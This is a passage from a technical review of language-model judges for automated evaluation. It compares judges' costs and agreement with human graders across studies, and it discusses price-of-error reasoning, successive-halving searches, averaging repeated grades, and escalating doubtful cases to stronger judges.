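The "overall" row also doesn't match the table's note, which defines it as the sum of all costs divided by the average of all accuracies. Each entry is actually the plain average of the four ratios above it. For Claude, (0.0260 + 0.0352 + 0.0230 + 0.0050) / 4 = 0.0223, whereas the note's formula would give about 0.082. The other three judges' figures would also be between three and four times as high under that formula. The judges would stay in the same order, but anyone who used the note to calculate the total cost from this row would get about a quarter to a third of the right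 answer.

In the essay row, GPT-4o cost more than twice as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its token prices were lower, at $2.50 against $3 per million for input and $10 against $15 for output. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, GPT-4o cost less, as expected. To cost so much more on the essays, it would have had to use roughly three times as many tokens as Claude, assuming a similar mix of input and output. Both judges read the same essays, so GPT-4o may have written much longer justifications or needed many retries, or the log may contain an error. The table gives no token counts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

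Llama had the lowest total cost and the highest average accuracy, so it is the only judge on the frontier in RAND's combined chart. On the essays alone, Gemini's tiny lead would put it on the frontier too, but a sample of ten essays is too small to show that the lead is real.

### What an avoided error is worth

A frontier narrows the field but doesn't pick a winner. For that, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add what they call the price of error, the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. The full cost of a judgment is then

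price of the call + price of error × error rate

(They also put a price on delay, which rarely matters for an evaluation that can run overnight.) Setting this equal for two judges gives a simple rule. The more expensive judge is worth buying when avoiding an error is worth more than

difference in price per call / difference in error rate

The two judges from the earlier sections cost $0.0016 and $0.162 an essay. This example uses invented error rates of 20% for the cheap judge and 12% for the expensive one. The expensive judge costs about 16 cents more per essay and makes 8 fewer errors per 100 essays, so each avoided error costs about $2. Over 500 essays, the publisher would pay an extra $80 for 40 fewer wrong grades. If a teacher who earns $30 an hour has to correct every wrong grade, the expensive judge saves money once a correction takes more than about four minutes.

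With more than two candidates, each judge on the frontier should be compared with the next one along it. Suppose a third judge costs 2 cents an essay and is wrong 14% of the time. The table shows the full cost per essay at three prices per error.

| Judge | Price per essay | Error rate | Error costs $0.10 | Error costs $3 | Error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.0016 | 20% | **$0.02** | $0.60 | $2.00 |
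| Middle | $0.02 | 14% | $0.03 | **$0.44** | $1.42 |
| Expensive | $0.162 | 12% | $0.17 | $0.52 | **$1.36** |

If each error costs $3, the middle-priced judge is the best choice, followed by the expensive one and then the cheap one. Moving from the cheap judge to the middle one costs 31 cents per avoided error, while moving from the middle one to the expensive one costs $7.10.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model, because mistakes cost far more than model calls. They tested six models on difficult mathematics questions and found that reasoning models were worth their price once an error cost more than $0.01 (according to the abstract) or $0.20 (according to the results section). Frohn's data support this conclusion. If chance agreement was about 50%, moving from the cheapest judge on his frontier to the best one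 avoids about 22 errors per 1,000 verdicts for an extra $3.61, or 16 cents per error. But the advice should be to buy the most accurate judge, which may not be the most expensive. Frohn's most expensive configuration, GPT-5.4 at high effort, cost $6.12 per 1,000 calls and had a lower kappa than Gemini 3.1 Pro at $3.88.

Putting a price on an error is the hard part. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333. This is surely too low, since it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. Still, a rough figure is often enough to choose a judge. In the invented example, the middle judge is the best choice for any price per error between 31 cents and $7.10.

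The error rates are uncertain too, and a small difference between them makes the cost per avoided error unstable. If the publisher had measured the 20% and 12% on two separate samples of 100 essays, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −2 to 18 points. An avoided error might cost as little as 90 cents, or the expensive judge might not avoid any. Grading the same essays with both judges would usually narrow the interval.

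The rule also treats all errors alike. When a judge screens responses for dangerous content, a missed danger probably matters more than a false alarm, so each type of error needs its own price and rate. If the publisher only wants an average grade, it should compare how far each judge's average is from the teacher's, rather than how often each judge is wrong.

### Drawing the curve for a third of the price

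Four models with three levels of reasoning effort and three prompts make 36 candidate configurations, and running them all on 900 graded essays takes 32,400 calls. A hundred essays will be enough to show that many of the 36 are bad. Successive halving saves money by dropping weak candidates early. The version here keeps a third of the candidates each round rather than half.

| Round | Configurations | Essays each | Calls |
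|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100 | 3,600 |
| 2 | Best 12 | 300 | 3,600 |
| 3 | Best 4 | 900 | 3,600 |

The total is 10,800 calls, a third of the full cost. At $0.162 a call, this would save about $3,500.

Salinas and colleagues used this method to search 4,480 configurations, which combined seven open-weight models with 80 prompts, four temperatures and a choice of showing each pair in one order or both. They ran all of them on 400 comparisons, then 1,200 of them on 1,200 comparisons, and finally 400 on the full set of 3,548. The search took 4.65 million judgments instead of 15.9 million and cost about $2,100.

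Salinas and colleagues rank judges by both accuracy and cost, because ranking by accuracy alone would eliminate the cheap judges in the first round. They rank the judges on the Pareto frontier first, set those aside, find the frontier of the remaining judges, and repeat until every judge has a rank. They break ties within a frontier in favor of a good spread, so the judges they keep range from cheap to expensive.

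Successive halving contributes only a factor of about three to the thousandfold saving in the paper's title. The rest comes from the comparison with an older approach, which has each candidate judge rank 20 AI models and checks the ranking against a human one. Salinas and colleagues estimate that this would cost over $2 million for 4,480 judges, apparently at GPT-4's prices. They instead measured agreement on single comparisons, which needs much less data to distinguish judges. With 6,500 judgments each, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was measurably better than a 32-billion one on agreement, while the rank correlations were too noisy to distinguish them.

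The main danger is dropping a good judge after an unlucky first round, and Salinas and colleagues warn that harsher cuts would raise this risk. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a judge's agreement rate is about 2.5 percentage points. In the smaller example, 100 essays give a standard error of about 4 points for a judge with 80% agreement, so the publisher might keep any judge close to the cutoff. If the publisher had only 100 graded essays in total, the first round would use 11, which is enough to rule out only very poor judges.

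Searching many configurations also inflates the best one's score, because that score is partly luck. Salinas and colleagues therefore tested their chosen judges on 3,000 new comparisons. The best judge matched 49% of the human verdicts and cost $0.48 per 1,000 comparisons. An existing prompt used with GPT-4o mini matched 50% and cost $1.20.

### When a curve expires

When prices change, the points on the curve move sideways. A publisher that has kept the token counts can easily update the curve by multiplying them by the new prices, without calling any model. A curve stored only in dollars, or in dollars per accuracy point, can't be updated this way.

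The settings need recording as well. Moon describes what a customer buys as a dated contract covering the model, effort setting, prompt, output limit and prices. When the effort setting is left blank, GPT-5.6 uses medium effort and Claude Fable 5 uses high, so two judges at "default" settings may not be comparable. A provider could also change its default later.

A cost curve becomes incomplete as new models are released. Dev and colleagues at RAND published their table of four judges in February 2026. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 commercially hosted judges that September, and none of the four was among them. Adding a model takes only one more run over the same graded sample, so the sample and the exact prompt are worth keeping.

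A new task or rubric is more serious because it can change how the judges rank. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost $12.18. Both were right on 92.5% of pairs from RewardBench, so paying more for GPT-6 did not improve accuracy there. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, GPT-6 was right 93.1% of the time and JEV 78.6%. At those average prices, using GPT-6 instead of JEV cost about 8 cents extra for each additional error avoided, which would be worth paying for almost any serious use.

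Costs also depend on the task. GPT-6's $12.18 comes from a small sample with equal numbers of items from three benchmarks. On the full set of 4,850 items, which had a different mix, it cost about $7.60 per 1,000. If the publisher moves from short essays to long reports, it will need new measurements for both axes. Grading a few dozen reports with the judges on the old frontier would be a cheap way to see how far their points have moved.

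## Do cheaper judges grade as well as expensive ones?

Whether cheaper judges grade as well as expensive ones depends on the task and on what counts as "cheap". The two example prices in earlier sections, $0.0016 and $0.162 a call, come from a study of mathematical proofs in which the expensive judge was no more accurate than the cheap one, but other studies have found a gap in accuracy. One model discussed below is a budget judge in one study and in the top tier in another.

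### Proofs with a reference solution

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compares cheap and expensive judges on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 Olympiad-style problems. Human experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted a 6 or 7 as a pass. The judges read the problem, a correct solution and the attempted proof. Grayzel chose three cheap open-weight judges using one sample of 200 proofs, then compared them with two expensive judges on another 200.

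| Judge | Matches human pass or fail | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation with human grades | Cost of 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Majority vote of the three cheap judges | 85.5% | 0.673 | 0.654 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | 0.645 | 0.704 | $28.61 |
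| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 84.0% | 0.655 | 0.714 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | 0.676 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | – | $0 |

Grayzel used a non-inferiority test to check whether a cheap judge is good enough. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it often misses a real difference when the sample is small. In a non-inferiority test, the tester sets the largest acceptable loss, here 5 percentage points of agreement, then computes a 90% interval for the cheap judge's agreement minus the expensive judge's on the same proofs. The cheap judge passes if the whole interval lies above −5 points. A judge that was really 5 points worse would pass only about 5% of the time.

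GPT-OSS was 2 points ahead of Opus, with an interval from −2 to +6, so it passed. DeepSeek and the majority vote also passed against Opus, and all three passed against Gemini. Gemma was 6 points behind Opus, with an interval from −9.5 to −3, and failed.

The 5-point margin is generous. Opus is only 14 points better than a rule that fails every proof, so a loss of 5 points would remove more than a third of its advantage. The table also reports the best of four GPT-OSS runs, which averaged 85.1%. Using that average, and accounting for all the proofs coming from 30 problems, Grayzel got an interval from −4.3 to +3.4 points. GPT-OSS still passes, but it would fail with a 4-point margin.

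Grayzel could afford to run the expensive judges only once, so nobody knows how typical their scores are. They still had higher rank correlations than the cheap judges, which suggests that they are better at telling a good proof from a slightly better one. But that difference may be due to chance in which proofs were sampled. The cheap judges' correlations rose to between 0.70 and 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs, but Grayzel couldn't afford to run the expensive judges on the full set. All the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so the study couldn't measure how well any of them awards partial credit.

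The hundredfold price difference also depends on which judge GPT-OSS is compared with. Gemini agreed with the human graders as often at its default setting as it did with high reasoning, for a quarter of the price. At the default setting, it cost 22 times as much as GPT-OSS.

### A different winner on 1,000 proofs

When Grayzel ran the cheap judges on the whole benchmark, DeepSeek overtook GPT-OSS. The table also shows two ways of combining the three verdicts. The human graders passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. The error counts are calculated from these totals and the precision and recall that Grayzel reports.

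| Judge or rule | Matches human | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 63 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 120 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 183 | 16 |
| Majority vote | 86.3% | 107 | 30 |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 45 | 76 |

The majority vote didn't beat the best single judge on either sample, although Grayzel had expected it to be the safest choice. On the first sample, it cost five times as much as GPT-OSS. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof avoids 62 of the majority's wrong passes but adds 46 wrong failures, which is worthwhile if passing a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a good one.

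The unanimous rule's small lead over DeepSeek could easily be chance. Grayzel recorded a prediction that the rule would win on the 600 proofs not used in earlier exploration, but it matched the human graders on 87.3% of them, the same as the majority vote and half a percentage point below DeepSeek alone. It did again pass fewer bad proofs than the majority vote.

Unanimity was also the most consistent rule. Over four runs on the 200 proofs, its agreement had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with about 2 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Running a single model three times gave much of the same benefit. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS three times and required all three runs to pass a proof, agreement was 88.8%, at a cost of about a dollar.

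The judges' ranking didn't carry over to another benchmark. On ProofBench, with 435 proofs, Gemma rose from last to first (kappa 0.730) and DeepSeek fell from first to last (0.609). All three still agreed substantially with the experts, and grading everything cost $2.74. This is good evidence that cheap judges as a group can grade proofs against a reference solution, but it also suggests that a ranking from one benchmark is an unreliable basis for choosing a judge for another.

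Some of the remaining errors are borderline. Of the 45 proofs that the unanimous rule wrongly passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the judges couldn't give. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and it agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18.

### Proofs without one

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models as judges on three sets of Olympiad-level proofs, including IMO-GradingBench. The judges received the problem and the proof but no correct solution. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good proofs and its accuracy on bad ones, ranged from 76.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini.

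The smaller models were also less consistent. When Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times, the smaller models gave three matching verdicts up to about 25% less often. Their main fault was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average than the expensive models. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a judge repeated a proof's faulty step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it.

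Grayzel suggests that a reference solution gives the judge what it would otherwise have to work out itself, which would explain why the gap closed. This is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. Naik and colleagues accepted only a perfect 7 as correct on that benchmark, and their main comparison didn't use high reasoning effort for the open-weight models. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS at its highest effort, which on the exploratory sample had raised its agreement from 72% to 84%. So reasoning effort might account for part of the difference. Running the same judges on the same proofs with and without the reference would isolate the reference's effect.

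Better prompts also closed much of the gap. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to find eight prompts that each make the judge check the proof in a different way. One, for example, has the judge check that a proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses. They ran the general prompt five times and the other seven once each, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were positive. On ProofBench, this raised the smallest Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs with three matching verdicts from 76.8% to 92.0%. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times helped less. At Grayzel's price for GPT-OSS, twelve calls would cost about 2 cents, less than one call to Gemini at its default setting.

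Reference answers also seem to help cheap judges outside mathematics. Han and colleagues had 54 older models and three people compare short factual answers with reference answers. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, reached a kappa of 0.81 with the human graders, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.77. Even with reference answers, 18 of the 54 models failed a basic test of correlation with the human scores.

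In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared answers with a reference and marked them right or wrong. They wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference was incomplete. A more expensive judge with the same instructions may well reject those answers too.

### Panels of very small models

*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges much cheaper than GPT-OSS-120B, Grayzel's cheapest judge. It compared a compact panel of five open-weight models, each with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, with a "frontier" panel of five open-weight models that included GPT-OSS-120B. Both panels graded answers by four AI agents, mostly to science and mathematics tasks, and decided by majority whether each answer met each written criterion.

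The compact panel cost 0.19 cents per criterion and the large one 6.4 cents, a saving of 97% (94–96% according to the abstract). The panels reached the same decision on 84% of criteria on average. The small models also disagreed more among themselves, splitting three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large ones. In one example, an answer restated a definition when the criterion required a proof. All five large models rejected the answer, but two of the five small ones gave it credit.

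Most of these differences did not affect the final scores. Between 70% and 87% of tasks got the same score from both panels, depending on the agent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score was 49.6% with the large panel and 37.3% with the compact one, while GPT-5.4's barely changed. Errors that affect models this unevenly are a serious problem for a leaderboard.

Looram and colleagues collected no human grades, so their study shows that the panels differ but not which is right. They recommend the compact panel for rough monitoring and the large one when individual decisions matter. That seems sensible, although the case for the large panel is based on its internal agreement, which is weaker evidence than it looks.

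### Small effects need a better judge

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) includes human grades. The researchers asked nine models to turn short lists of claims into sentences in four languages. Some lists were true, and others contained false statements, such as a wrong date for a battle. Judges then graded from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences reported the list, whether or not it was true.

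The researchers graded 540 outputs to tune the judge's instructions and kept another 108 for a final test. The table uses a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, tuning sample | Weighted kappa, held-out sample | Exact matches, held-out sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
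| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Opus 5 agreed best with the human grades on both samples, but Kochelka and colleagues considered it too expensive for all 102,492 outputs. They picked Kimi as the best balance of agreement and cost. With only 108 held-out outputs, the first four judges are too close to rank. DeepSeek is clearly behind, even though the researchers had tuned the instructions with it, which should have given it an advantage. The sample may exaggerate its weakness, however, because the researchers deliberately included many outputs that DeepSeek had given low grades in an early trial. Since most outputs were good, this probably brought in more of its mistakes.

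The choice of judge changed the study's result. False facts lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points when DeepSeek graded the sentences and by 0.049 when Kimi graded the same ones. If they had used only DeepSeek, the researchers might have concluded that models resist facts they don't believe.

Even Kimi may not be accurate enough to measure an effect this small. It graded sentences about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, and sentences about false facts 0.16 points higher. The difference between those two errors is about four times the effect measured from Kimi's grades. Evaluators comparing two conditions should check that the judge's error is the same in both, because overall agreement with people doesn't show this.

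### When people barely agree

The next table comes from *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents open-source software for running judge evaluations. The judges compared pairs of chatbot responses that members of the public had already voted on. Two more runs, with prompts from older benchmarks, gave similar results.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
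|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14–0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.36 | 0.11 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | $0.43 | 0.12 | 0.09–0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.44 | 0.13 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | $0.47 | 0.17 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | $0.74 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | $4.07 | 0.14 | 0.11–0.17 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | $4.16 | 0.15 | 0.12–0.18 |

Gemma was the cheapest judge and tied for the highest kappa, while the two larger Qwen models cost 16 times as much and did no better. However, most of the intervals overlap, and every kappa is low. The table also includes no very expensive judges. Grayzel's run of Opus 4.7 cost $162 per 1,000 proofs, about 40 times as much as the most expensive judge in the table.

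The low values reflect the votes as much as the judges. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa with the public votes was only 0.2. (They write that the judges outperform this figure, but the highest value in the table is 0.17.) If careful people reach only 0.2, an excellent judge can't score much higher than a mediocre one, so a tie on such data is weak evidence that the cheap judge is as good as the expensive one.

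He and colleagues found something similar with newer and more powerful models. They had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rate code summaries, code readability and descriptions of software changes, and found no consistent improvement over the best judges from the original studies, such as GPT-4. Paying more for a judge may not improve grading on subjective questions like these, but that doesn't make a cheap judge's grades more trustworthy.

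### Cheap and expensive judges make the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows why it is risky to skip human grades and trust a cheap judge because it usually agrees with an expensive one. The paper compares two "decision models", which return only probabilities, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 human-labeled judgments in nine sets. The decision models are JEV, from the previous section, and Decider, an open-weight model from Perplexity.

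JEV made all its judgments for 6.3 cents. The three language models cost 29, 325 and 66 times as much, so even the most expensive came to about $20. In 27 accuracy comparisons, JEV was significantly ahead in four and significantly behind in four. Eight were close enough to call a tie, and eleven were inconclusive. Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. Switching to more expensive models from the same three companies didn't change the results much.

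The judges often failed on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' verdicts on 84 of JEV's most confident errors. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the more expensive models, the figure was 94.8%. The language models also repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with 47.9% expected.

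An example with invented numbers shows what this does to the value of agreement. Suppose two judges each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right.

| When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong | How often they agree | How often an agreed verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 70% of the time | 88% | 84% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

As the judges' errors overlap more, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their grades are correct. In the last row, the second judge adds no information. The 84% agreement between the panels in *AsymmetryZero* could therefore include many shared mistakes. Overlapping errors also limit how much an evaluator gains by combining judges, as a later section discusses.

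Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed. But the pattern also appeared on items where the raters all agreed.

Of the nine sets, the essays by English learners should worry the publisher most. Human raters put 36% of their grades in the top two of five levels, while JEV and the three language models put no more than about 4% there. JEV, Luna and DeepSeek matched the human grade only 13–15% of the time and Gemini 30%, while one human rater matched the others 51% of the time. A publisher that compared these judges only with one another would see several models giving the essays similarly low grades. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

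Decider, whose list price was even lower than JEV's, matched the human grade on 47–51% of these judgments, depending on how the question was phrased. The researchers can't explain this result. Decider's good results on another set, HelpSteer2, are less surprising, since its training data included that set's labels.

### Three conditions that favor a cheap judge

Providing a reference answer has the most support as a way to help cheaper judges grade as well as expensive ones. Grayzel's result held up on two proof benchmarks, and Han and colleagues found small models among the best judges of short answers. Naik and colleagues found a gap between cheaper and expensive judges without references, but no study here changed only the reference, so how much it helps is uncertain. The reference must also cover all the acceptable answers.

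Moderate evidence suggests that cheaper judges compare better with expensive ones on **pass-or-fail decisions** than on finer scales. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 330 answers against references. When correct and incomplete answers were counted as the same grade, Llama matched the human grades on 280 answers and Claude on 277. When they were counted separately, Llama matched on only 179 and Claude on 227. These are old models, but JEV showed the same tendency, with three of its four significant wins on yes-or-no criteria and all four losses on graded scales. Decider is the main exception, since most of its wins were on graded scales.

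Price doesn't predict accuracy well on graded scales, either. On the model-written mathematics answers from Mao and colleagues, typical errors ranged from 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did better than GPT-5.2. In several examples on real student work, a judge identified the student's mistake but still gave too many points.

Of the factors that might help cheap judges in particular, **a clear rubric** has the least support. Grayzel's judges did well with general instructions and without the marking scheme for each problem. Looram and colleagues gave both panels the same written criteria, but the small models still applied them less consistently. The best evidence in favor comes from Naik and colleagues, whose specialized prompts brought small models close to large ones. But wording also affects expensive judges, since one strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's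 balanced accuracy by about 27 points.

An expensive judge is most worth paying for when it has to find subtle flaws without a reference, or when the result depends on a small difference between two conditions. Very small models are also a poor choice when individual decisions matter.

The publisher's essays have no reference answer and six possible grades, so a cheap judge may grade them poorly. An expensive judge may too, as the English learners' essays show. The publisher already has a teacher's grades for 100 essays, and testing several judges on them would cost at most about $16 per judge at the prices above. A sample of that size was enough to show that DeepSeek was a poor judge in the faithfulness study, although 200 proofs were too few to identify the best of Grayzel's judges.

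## Can cheap judgments be combined to replace an expensive judge?

A cheap judge that grades poorly on its own may still be useful in combination. An evaluator can average several of its grades, send its doubtful cases to an expensive judge, or use a sample of trusted grades to estimate its error and correct for it. Averaging reduces random error but leaves bias. Sending doubtful cases to an expensive judge saves money if the cheap judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Correction removes bias as well, but it requires trusted grades, and for the newest models it reduces the number needed by at most about half.

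### Eight grades from one judge

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging a judge's grades on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. Each question has four responses, one of them better than the rest. The judge grades each response from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the best one gets the highest grade, with ties counted as failures. The table compares one grade per response with the average of three or eight. Costs are relative to one grade per response from GPT-5.4.

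| Judge | One grade | Three grades | Eight grades | Cost of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The smallest model gained the most, at 19 points, and the average of its eight grades was about as accurate as one grade from GPT-5.4, at 40% of the price. Eight grades cost five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input once when a single call asks for several outputs. All the judges ran with reasoning switched off. Lail and Markham note that reasoning may also reduce noise, so a judge that reasons first might gain less from averaging.

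About 70% of the improvement came by the third grade, which is roughly what the arithmetic of averaging predicts. For k grades of the same response,

(typical error)² = bias² + noise²/k

Averaging three grades from the same judge removes two-thirds of the noise variance, and adding five more removes only another fifth. Suppose a judge is half a point too harsh on average and its grades also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Its typical error is 0.78 points with one grade, 0.61 with three and 0.54 with eight. No number of repeats will bring the error below 0.5, because averaging doesn't correct the harshness.

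Much of the gain on RewardBench 2 may come from breaking ties. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of questions when it graded each response once and on 4.5% when eight grades were averaged. The share of questions on which it preferred a worse response outright rose from 7.9% to 14.0%, so averaging resolved some ties in favor of a worse response. If every tie had been between the best response and one other, tossing a coin would have raised the single-grade result to about 82%, as high as the result with eight grades. The actual figure would be lower, because some ties probably involve three responses or leave out the best one. Averaging is most valuable when the judge has to pick a winner from close candidates. The publisher only wants an average over many essays, which already smooths out most of the noise.

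Bias was clearest on questions with exact formatting instructions, where GPT-5.4 picked the right response only 44.7% of the time even after eight grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the same criticism of pipelines that combine several prompts or samples without estimating how often the judge passes bad responses and fails good ones. Using different judges, as in the rotation described earlier, can offset their biases, but only where those biases differ.

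Similar accuracy also doesn't make two judges interchangeable. With eight grades each, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 chose the same winner on 78.7% of questions.

### One more sentence in the prompt

Lail and Markham's cheapest improvement was to add one sentence, which varied with the type of question, to the judge's general instructions. This cost only a few input tokens. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the answer accurate. They wrote all the sentences before collecting any data, so they could not tune them to the results. GPT-5.4 improved from 71.7% to 74.7% with one grade and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight.

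The best result in the study was 85.8%, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight grades and the extra sentence, at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 grade. Lail and Markham report a gain of 13.5 points, measured against a single grade by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gain over a single grade by GPT-5.4, the model they use for the cost comparison, is 14.1 points. The extra sentence added only one point, as Haiku reached 84.8% without it.

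The sentence can also lower accuracy. It raised GPT-5.4's single-grade accuracy on mathematics by 12 points, but lowered Sonnet's accuracy with eight grades from 89.0% to 75.3%. With 183 mathematics questions, that drop is too large to attribute to chance. An evaluator should therefore test a new criterion on a graded sample with the judge that will use it.

Lail and Markham also showed the judge an example that GPT-5.4 had already graded, to anchor its scale. This improved a single grade by one or two points but did not reliably improve an average of eight grades.

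### Sending on the doubtful cases

Escalation uses the cheap judge on everything and the expensive judge only where the cheap one seems unsure. The average cost per item is

price of cheap judge + share sent on × price of expensive judge

Using a cheap judge on every case, and an expensive judge only on the cases the cheap one leaves unsettled, can cost less than using the expensive judge throughout. The cheap judge must settle more than 1% of the cases if the expensive judge costs 100 times as much, and more than a third if it costs three times as much.

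Lail and Markham used GPT-5.4 mini as the cheap judge and GPT-5.4, at roughly three times the price, as the expensive one. They treated variation among mini's eight grades as a sign of doubt and used GPT-5.4's grade for any response where the variation passed a threshold. In another version, responses with more variation got more GPT-5.4 grades, up to an average of two per response. That version scored 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Averaging mini's grades scored higher and cost less, at 79.2% and 1.2 times the baseline. The 74.9% comes from only about 340 questions, so the size of the difference in scores is uncertain.

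The method failed mainly because variation barely predicted errors. When one wrong verdict and one right verdict are picked at random, the wrong one has more variation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Variation also can't reveal errors that a judge makes consistently. The four-way format contributed to the failure too, because replacing the grade of one response rarely changes which of the four comes first.

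Escalation worked much better for Li and colleagues, who used JEV, the service that returns only probabilities, as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. They fixed the confidence threshold in advance and tested the system on 1,610 new pairs of responses. JEV sent on 31% of them, and the combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of its price. (The saving was smaller than the share of pairs JEV kept, probably because the doubtful ones make GPT-6 reason for longer.)

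The system saved less on harder pairs. JEV sent on 25% of pairs from RewardBench and 65% from JudgeBench. In a further test on two new sets, where JEV alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, it sent on 74%. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy in that test but saved only a quarter of the cost.

Li and colleagues also tried seven other cheap first judges, but none kept the system within two points of GPT-6 on both RewardBench and JudgeBench while saving at least 30% on each. When they chose the threshold that performed best on about 100 labelled pairs, the system had a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring a lower confidence bound on accuracy to meet the target cut that risk to about 5%.

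A poor first judge leaves little or none of the saving. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes an experiment in which the first judge was little better than chance, so the system had to send 92–100% of the items on to the expensive judge to meet the quality standard.

Overlapping errors limit the gain in accuracy even when the first judge is good. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on seven sets of human-labelled judgments, escalation matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost but seldom beat it by much. With the more expensive models, the largest gain was 3.7 points, on HelpSteer2, where the best single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right only 49.1% of the time. A cheaper Gemini model scored 54.3% on the same pairs by itself, so switching to it would have helped more than escalating.

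### Judges that can decline to answer

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the last judge decline to give a verdict as well, so it can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. The user picks a target, say 85%, and provides about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. The software first accepts only the judge's most confident verdicts, then lowers the confidence threshold step by step until it can no longer rule out a disagreement rate above 15%.

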